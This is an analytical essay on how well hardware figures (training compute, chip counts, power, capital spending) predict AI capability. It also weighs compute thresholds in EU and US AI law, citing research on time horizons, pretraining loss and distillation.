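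Two of the factors, utilisation and the share of time given to training, can't exceed 100%. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% is worth about seven months of growth at 4.5-fold a year, and a developer can do it only once. Outsiders know very little about how developers divide their machines' time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this division as one of three things the public should be able to see.

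The factors also affect one another. Some techniques, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so slower growth in compute could slow the gains from algorithms.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect time horizon, a measure of AI capability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times how long software tasks take human professionals. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's was about four minutes, and the best models' time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

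Whitfill and his co-authors assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of compute for experiments. In their model the time horizon then follows a simple rule:

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

If compute grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of seven. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model's forecast for when AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moves from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute, which would shorten these delays.

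### Five criteria

A good hardware figure for predicting AI should meet five criteria:

1. It measures the kind of work that AI does.
2. It covers the machines that AI developers use.
3. It moves early enough to be useful.
4. Its link to capability survives changes of method.
5. It has not become a target.

One way to check whether a figure measures the right work is to see whether it rises when a chipmaker improves a chip for AI. When NVIDIA made such an improvement by giving up 64-bit speed for 4-bit speed, a forecaster tracking 64-bit speed would have recorded a collapse.

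Incomplete coverage matters less if the share covered stays constant. A list that always included a tenth of the world's AI computing would still show correctly how fast that computing grew. The TOP500's share shrank as AI moved into companies that had no reason to take part.

How much warning a hardware figure gives depends partly on when people can see it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in 2023, so its training compute could have given several months' warning, but outsiders estimated it only after the release. Forecasters can extend the trend in the price of computing decades ahead, but they can't tell from it when anyone will spend enough to train a particular model.

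The link to capability is the hardest of these to check in advance. Pretraining loss, a model's error at predicting text before any further training, is a good example. It isn't a hardware figure, but it directly measures what the compute in that first stage achieved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The losses barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

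The models themselves improved a great deal over those years, mainly through reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's December article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compares several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index that Ho and colleagues developed:

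| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3, so ranking these models by loss would put the wrong one first.

The loss trend itself then sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They had data on only 13 models, and OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the exact ratio may not mean much.

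### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, an idea now known as Goodhart's law. One example is a school that teaches only what is in the exam because it is judged by exam results. Supercomputer owners do something similar when they tune a machine for Linpack, though the damage to the ranking is small.

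Pachocki's proposal could turn loss into a target. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But according to oaoage's summary, a developer can change a model's loss by training or testing it differently. A limit might also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

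Even an honest comparison between companies is difficult. David Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the second model would seem to have reached that range just by splitting the text into smaller pieces.

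Counting FLOP avoids this problem, but a law that applies above a certain training total still gives developers a reason to stay below that total.

### Why two rising lines prove little

OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew exponentially between 2018 and 2025, at almost the same rate. This is weaker evidence that compute predicts capability than it seems. If two quantities each grow at a constant rate, their logarithms both rise in straight lines, and any two rising straight lines have a correlation of exactly 1, even if the quantities are unrelated.

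Across AlexNet, GPT, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4, the logarithm of training compute has a 0.99 correlation with the logarithm of the Linpack score of the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 at the time. None of those supercomputers trained any of those systems, but improvements in chips throughout the period helped increase both figures.

It is more useful to check whether the hardware figure's growth rate changes when the pace of AI progress does. The top Linpack speed fails this check because its growth slowed after 2018 while AI progress sped up. One can also compare models from the same time that used different amounts of compute, because the date then can't explain differences in their performance.

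The best test of a hardware figure is to publish a forecast based on it in advance and then compare the forecast with what happens. The forecast also needs to beat a simpler one, such as one that extends last year's benchmark scores. If the two are equally good, the hardware figure has added nothing.

Few of the early forecasts allowed such a test. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predicted dates for human-level AI and found that experts' dates were much like everyone else's. They noted that experts do better when they break a problem into parts and get feedback on their guesses. The six factors make this possible, because a forecaster can check at least some of them every year. Cotra's forecast was wrong about the date, but she gave a separate growth rate for algorithms, so people could later find the mistake.

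### How well compute predicts capability

Compute predicts a model's performance well when little else changes. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used small models to predict the average error of larger ones on 17 tasks. This worked even for models with more than 20 times the compute, as long as they had the same training data. Scores on individual tasks were much harder to predict.

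Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training method is nearly the same but the compute varies. Across 30 data points, compute explained 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% when they also adjusted for some models being trained on too little text for their size. This supports the idea that more compute produces more capable models, but the study covers only two families, they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

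Predicting the best models of the near future is a harder test. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used 38 models' scores on six benchmarks, fitting their methods to the earlier models and predicting the scores of the later ones. They compared training compute with a simpler indicator, a model's release date.

Some methods went straight from compute or date to a benchmark score. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating from people's votes between chatbots or a single score that summarised the other benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points:

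| Method | Error using training compute | Error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through people's votes | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a summary of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date did better than compute in two of the three comparisons, including the most accurate one. But compute was much better at predicting scores for all the models, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for the date.

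The two results are consistent. Small and large models come out in the same month, so release date doesn't indicate a model's size. But developers of leading models all use a great deal of compute and the latest algorithms, so for those models the date reflects both, while a FLOP total measures only compute. The differences between methods could partly be luck, because there were few leading models to test and some test periods lasted only two months.

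When forecasting new models, the researchers used only the release date, because most leading developers no longer published their training compute.

### Capability trends also break

Extending the trend in test scores is a strong alternative to using any hardware figure, but it can also fail badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted scores up to six months ahead. On three measures, a single straight line did worse than separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models, and progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models. The fourth measure, on which models get only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

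The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points per year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 points per year afterward. Someone who extended the earlier trend for two years would have expected a gain of 12 points, but the actual gain was 28. The change couldn't have been predicted from training compute either, because it kept growing at about its usual rate.

It is also hard to tell how sharply a trend has changed. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that progress in Anthropic's models sped up 1.86-fold if one puts the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if one puts it at the next version, Opus 4.6. The blogger nostalgebraist argues that progress in OpenAI's models sped up once, in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's once, in late 2025, by about the same factor. A chart that shows only the best model at each date mixes these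 two speedups.

Equal proportional increases in task length also don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that AI systems had about as much difficulty with half-hour tasks as with two-minute ones. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a valid measurement of the human time and used an expert's estimate. METR hasn't added any points to its chart since May.

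### The case for hardware figures

Hardware figures avoid some of these problems. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every step is the same size. Computation, measured in FLOP, does have such a scale, and 2 × 10^25 FLOP is exactly twice 10^25 FLOP.

Hardware also changes slowly. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so next year's supply depends largely on decisions companies have already made. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of money and ordinary work, from insight, which takes a new idea. They think people predict grind fairly well, and they call Moore's law an extreme example. They suggest it would have held under many different versions of history, as long as there was a market economy and no great catastrophe. But they criticise forecasts that go straight from Moore's law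 to AI without showing that AI needs no new insights.

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, put very little weight on extending hardware trends to human-level AI. He still thought it was easier to predict how much computation a given sum would buy in twenty years than which kind of computer would provide it. He also cited a large review of past technology forecasts, in which forecasts based on numerical trends had usually done better than those based on expert judgment.

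Finally, hardware is hard to fake. A company can raise its benchmark score by training a model on similar questions, but it can't run a cluster of 100,000 chips without having them. It can easily hide chips, though, so published figures are more likely to understate computing power than to overstate it.

### Scoring four candidates

The table compares top Linpack speed with three alternatives, and its ratings are judgments. Price-performance, which Moravec used for his later forecasts, is the computing speed a dollar buys.

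| Criterion | Top Linpack speed | Price-performance | Training compute | Capability trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures AI's work | Poor: 64-bit arithmetic | Good, if it uses the speed of AI arithmetic | Good | Good for the tasks in the tests |
| Covers AI developers' machines | Poor: most don't take part | Fair: misses chips that companies make for themselves | Fair: many totals are secret | Good for released models |
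| Moves early | Poor since AI machines overtook the list | Good over decades, poor over a few years | Poor: estimates usually follow release | Poor: gives no warning of a break |
| Keeps its link to capability | Poor | Poor: leaves out spending and algorithms | Fair: works best within a model family | Good: measures capability directly |
| Is not a target | Fair: owners tune for the test | Fair: sellers advertise flattering speeds | Fair: some laws now use it | Poor: developers train for similar tasks |

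One serious failure can ruin a forecast, so adding up the ratings would be misleading. Price-performance does quite well on most criteria. But if the price of computing halves every two and a half years (Cotra's rate), better price-performance accounts for less than a fifth of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. Greater spending and longer training runs account for the rest.

Training compute is the best of the three hardware figures, but a capability trend is probably a better starting point for predicting the leading models a year ahead. Hardware figures are most useful when growth is about to change. A forecaster who tracks chip supply and developers' spending separately might foresee a chip shortage two years away or a drop in spending, which a trend in test scores can't show.

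## Training compute as today's indicator

Training compute avoids the most obvious faults of the supercomputer ranking because it measures the total computation a developer used to train a model, rather than how fast a machine can run. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written it into law. But it now does badly on two of the five criteria. Outsiders often have to guess a model's total, and even when they know it, they can infer less about the model's abilities than they could a few years ago.

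### How outsiders estimate a total

One method uses the rule of about six FLOP per weight for each token. Calculating the output takes two of them. The other four go into working backwards through the layers, half to trace the error back to each layer's inputs and half to find the adjustment for each weight:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation.

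The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese company that later made R1-Zero, gives enough figures to estimate training compute in two ways. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s, which have a 16-bit peak of 989 teraflop/s, so at full speed the chips would have done 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates agree if the chips averaged 35% of their peak speed, which is normal.

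Someone who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. Any figure from 20% to 50% would be reasonable, which gives 1.9 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and the chips' 8-bit peak is twice as high. With that peak, the same utilisation range gives 3.8 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Careful estimates could therefore differ by a factor of five, even for a model whose chip-hours are public. Someone who mistakenly put all 671 billion weights into the six-FLOP formula would get an estimate 18 times too high.

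Most leading developers publish neither set of figures, so outsiders rely on leaks or work backwards from what a model seems to cost to run. Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use 650 billion weights per token and were trained on 120 tokens for each of those weights. This implies 78 trillion training tokens and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In December he wrote in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that he now leaned towards 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, which lowers the total to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of his first guess.

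Both sets of numbers are plausible. Nesov checks his guesses against the profit Anthropic seems to make when customers use its models, and he could make the smaller model fit by assuming that the chips run less efficiently. With his method, an error in model size also causes a larger error in the compute estimate. If training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, training compute grows with the square of that number, so cutting the weights by 30% cuts the compute by about half.

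### The legal lines

Laws most often define a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) by compute, according to Third Way's *What are frontier AI models*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

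The threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous enough to need these rules, and the Commission can apply them to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission accepts either method of estimating compute, as long as the developer believes its estimate is within 30% of the actual figure. Developers also have to count the compute they use to generate synthetic training data.

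The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The order also applied to computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster takes about a month to perform 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but states kept the 10^26 threshold.

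According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised this figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. They also excluded models below the compute threshold for the same reason.

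New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and covered only models whose computing had cost more than $100 million. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

### Kaplan's statement

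According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the American compute threshold, many by a wide margin. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic seems to count much as California does.

Those models therefore don't meet California's definition of a frontier model, although some were among the best in the world. Anthropic probably still has duties under the law, because a company qualifies as a frontier developer once it has begun training one model above the threshold. Nesov thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it. But SB 53 requires a public report before release only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic can choose whether to publish one for the others.

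Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in ability, yet he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers use compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and the training compute reported for a finished model leaves out most of those experiments. Two companies could report the same training compute for models of very different quality because one had used ten times as much compute on earlier research.

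The statement also matters for proposed international agreements. The LessWrong user backslashN points to a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. This is assumed to be safe because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use those advances. If leading models need less computing than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

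Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If an early version of Fable took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's better methods cut the compute needed to a third, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP. That would take about 32,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running for three months at 40% utilisation, which would be hard to hide. Another threefold reduction would lower that to about 11,000 chips.

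### More ability from the same pretraining

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for little extra compute. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from V3's pretrained weights, and reported in 2025 that the additional training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 needed. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. Anthropic saw smaller gains of the same kind. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index.

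Reinforcement learning won't always use so little compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, its charts showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. For a model trained that way, a total that covers only pretraining would miss about half the compute. Reinforcement learning is harder for outsiders to estimate, though. The model spends much of that stage generating text one token at a time, and the chips are often idle while they wait for data from memory, so an estimate based on chip-hours and normal training utilisation will tend to be too high.

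Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers, takes even less compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two ways of improving a model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement learning applied directly to it, and 72.6% after training instead on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had produced largely with R1. If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the training took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute Alibaba had used for pretraining. The New York bill of June 2025 allowed for this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

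The table uses the six-FLOP rule for V3 and for Alibaba's model, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Meta reported the figure for Llama 3.1 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 3.8 × 10^25 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 39.2% |
| Alibaba's 32-billion model, distilled from R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% |
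| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 79.8% |

The model trained with by far the most compute has the lowest score, and it is the only one above the EU's compute threshold. The contest exaggerates the difference because it has few questions and reinforcement learning works unusually well on mathematics. On the broader MMLU exam, Llama and V3 scored nearly the same, at 88.6% and 88.5%, though V3, released five months later, used less than a tenth of the compute.

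Even within one company, a more capable model can take less compute to train. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning was giving better returns than a larger pretraining run, and OpenAI had neither the time nor the chips to do both at full scale. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably needing more compute again.

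### Computing spent when the model runs

A finished model can also do better if its users let it work longer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), the researcher Andy Jones measured the trade-off between computing during training and computing during play by training many programs to play the board game Hex. He found that, within limits, a program could match one trained with ten times as much compute by using about 15 times as much compute per move.

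Language models can make a similar trade if something can check their answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an open model from DeepSeek a set of real programming problems. It solved 15.9% of them in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each and no additional training compute, it solved 56%, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

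A training threshold can't include the computing a model does after its release, because that depends on how people use it. Any one answer also takes very little computing by comparison. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning performs about 10^16 FLOP, a ten-billionth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Someone could use a thousand times as much computing on an important problem and still be far below the legal thresholds.

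### The dispute over thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the most careful case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They called training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, but the best measure available for deciding which models to examine more closely. A developer can calculate it before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders can check it against records of chip use. A threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford to reach it. Training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million if an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation.

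The argument for a training compute threshold depends on using it only as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine what precautions the developer has to take. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork, so false alarms don't matter much.

The same year, Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her example was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights that outperforms the older Falcon model with 180 billion. By the six-FLOP rule, Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. She also thought governments had given little justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26.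 She recommended that governments that do use thresholds adjust them as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the compute thresholds and add other measures, and Hooker's proposals would leave some role for compute. The papers disagree mainly about whether a crude filter is better than none while governments develop something else.

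The evidence since 2024 supports Hooker's view of how well compute tracks ability. A first filter can tolerate false alarms, but a dangerous model below the compute threshold never reaches the second stage. Kaplan's statement implies that very capable models now fall below that threshold. This is a more serious problem for California than for the EU, where the Commission can still bring such a model under its rules. SB 53's drafters expected the problem and warned in the law's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need further legislation.

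Heim and Koessler are still right that the figure for training compute is available early. Most of the abilities in this dispute became clear only after the model had been trained and tested, which is too late for a rule about how to train it safely. A regulator who wants a warning before training has few other numbers to use.

### Old errors, repaired and repeated

Using training compute as the indicator fixes the hardware errors in the supercomputer forecasts. It includes only operations that took place, so forecasters no longer have to assume that AI researchers will get access to a government machine, or guess how much of its benchmark speed their programs can reach. The choice of 64-bit arithmetic does not distort the figure either. Precision still causes some trouble, because under the laws, a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

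A fixed legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP repeats the early forecasts' mistake of ignoring software progress, because it ties a level of danger to an amount of training compute regardless of the methods used. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 takes about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, whereas a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year. If outside estimates of training compute have been too high, as Kaplan reports for Anthropic's models, the first forecast may be too high as well. A moving threshold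 would keep the number of models manageable, but because it would rise with the largest run, it would leave out new models with the same dangerous abilities as models it covered a year earlier.

Secrecy is still a problem because AI developers choose whether to publish their training compute totals, just as supercomputer owners chose whether to enter the TOP500. Regulators can demand the figures, but the public generally can't.

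The compute used in leading training runs is growing fivefold a year, so a developer that uses 10% less to stay below a legal threshold falls behind by only about three weeks. Deliberate avoidance would be hard to prove, because developers also want smaller models that are cheaper to run. Even a binding limit on pretraining might not slow developers much. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises one of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

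Some proposals now rely less on any single number. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic wants to combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of how well they can escape monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI they do. In November, California's government recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers and gain the power to limit AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Each of these proposals would require access to companies' models or staff, whereas anyone who knows how many chips were used and for how long can at least attempt to estimate training compute.

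## Chip counts, power and spending as today's indicators

Most leading developers don't publish their training compute, so forecasters also watch chip sales, electricity supplies and capital spending. These are harder to hide, because chipmakers report revenue to investors and a data centre the size of a small town shows up in satellite photographs. Forecasters can use them to get a good idea of how much computing power will exist in one to three years, but a much poorer idea of how much of it will go into any particular model.

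### One chip, many speeds

NVIDIA's DGX B200 is a server with eight B200 chips. Its data sheet (NVIDIA, 2024) advertises 72 petaflop/s for training and 144 petaflop/s for inference (running a finished model). Both figures depend on short number formats and on a feature called sparsity. If half of a network's weights are zero, in a fixed pattern, the chip can skip multiplying by those zeros. NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, which the Linpack rules forbid.

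Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists the B200's peak speeds in each format:

| Number format | Without sparsity (teraflop/s) | With sparsity (teraflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 37 | – |
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| 4-bit | 9,000 | 18,000 |

The server's eight chips provide the advertised 144 petaflop/s at 18,000 teraflop/s each, and the advertised training speed of 72 petaflop/s at 9,000 each. A developer who trains in 16 bits without sparsity, as is still common, has a peak of 18 petaflop/s, a quarter of the advertised training speed. At the 18% utilisation that Reflection averaged for Beam, the server would do about 3.2 petaflop/s of useful work, less than a twentieth of that advertised speed. A later version of the sheet (NVIDIA, 2026) lists the lower figures beside the higher ones.

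Comparisons between chip generations can mislead even without sparsity. NVIDIA describes its Blackwell Ultra chip as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, which came out about three years earlier. The new chip does 15 petaflop/s in 4-bit arithmetic. Slides by NVIDIA's Tirumala and Wong (2024) show that the H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so the company seems to have used the H100's 8-bit speed of about 2 petaflop/s. In 16-bit arithmetic, the new chip is only about 2.3 times as fast. Over three years, a 7.5-fold gain is 96% a year and a 2.3-fold gain is 32% a year. A forecaster who extended the 96% rate would be assuming that chipmakers can keep switching to shorter numbers, which they can't do many more times.

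The 4-bit speed matters to companies that run models for customers. NVIDIA reports that its 4-bit format often loses less than about 1% in accuracy compared with 8 bits, and it takes up less memory. But when a model writes text, its speed is usually limited by how fast the chip can read memory, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* points out. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. A B200 reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read all the weights about 114 times a second and write about 114 tokens a second for a single user. Its arithmetic circuits could handle 32,000 tokens a second. Serving many users in one batch narrows the gap, but the advertised speed is still a poor guide to how many people the chip can serve.

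### H100 equivalents

To add up different chips, forecasters convert them into a common unit, usually the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed without sparsity by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraflop/s. Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPUv7 each count as about 2.3 H100s. This method removes the worst distortions in advertised speeds, but it still assumes that every chip reaches the same share of its peak speed and that arithmetic limits the work.

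Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million were running by then, because chips take months to install. Sales are therefore a useful leading indicator of running capacity, but only months ahead.

Chip owners and chip users are often different companies. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s, more than anyone else, but it rents out many of them and uses others for jobs such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many the leading AI developers were using in December 2025:

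| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for the top two overlap so much that outsiders can't be sure which was ahead. This year SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of its first Colossus data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. A forecast of the next Grok model's quality based on the chips in that building would therefore count computing power rented to a competitor.

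### Gigawatts

Of these developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from these figures. OpenAI rents mostly NVIDIA hardware, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity contained the same mix of chips that NVIDIA was selling at the time, and divides the power by what each type needs. Including its share of the power used by servers and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090 watts.

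By these figures, a gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. OpenAI's power tripled in 2025 while its computing power more than quadrupled, so a forecaster who tracked only power would have missed part of the growth.

A second estimate, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 and 384,000.

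Gigawatt figures may also measure different things. Some cover only the computing equipment, while others include cooling and other losses, which can add 10% to 70%. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI explains that this total uses the chips' rated draw and leaves out the rest of the data centre. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI allows 1,450 watts for it in a working server, so the sites probably need nearly twice as much power as the reported total.

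More importantly, much of the forecast capacity doesn't exist yet. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts running at the end of 2025. Outside analysts expected it to have 5 to 6 by the end of this year, most of which must have been under construction or contract when they made the forecast. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, OpenAI's power would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than before. The plan is plausible, but counting the 12 gigawatts as existing capacity, like the 1.9, would be similar to accepting the outlandish estimates for unbuilt machines that the founders of the TOP500 wanted to keep out.

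Construction is the most useful stage to watch, because a half-finished building is expensive to abandon and nobody can train a model in it yet. In May, Epoch AI reported that the owners of Colossus 2 were aiming for about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, and by November the site had passed that. Other projects take much longer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta is helping to pay for data centres in Texas and Louisiana that it will start leasing in 2028 and 2029.

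### Capital spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment this year, by Fitzgerald's count. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar figure and puts it at nearly three times the level of two years ago. In January the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion, so even a forecast for the current year was about an eighth too low.

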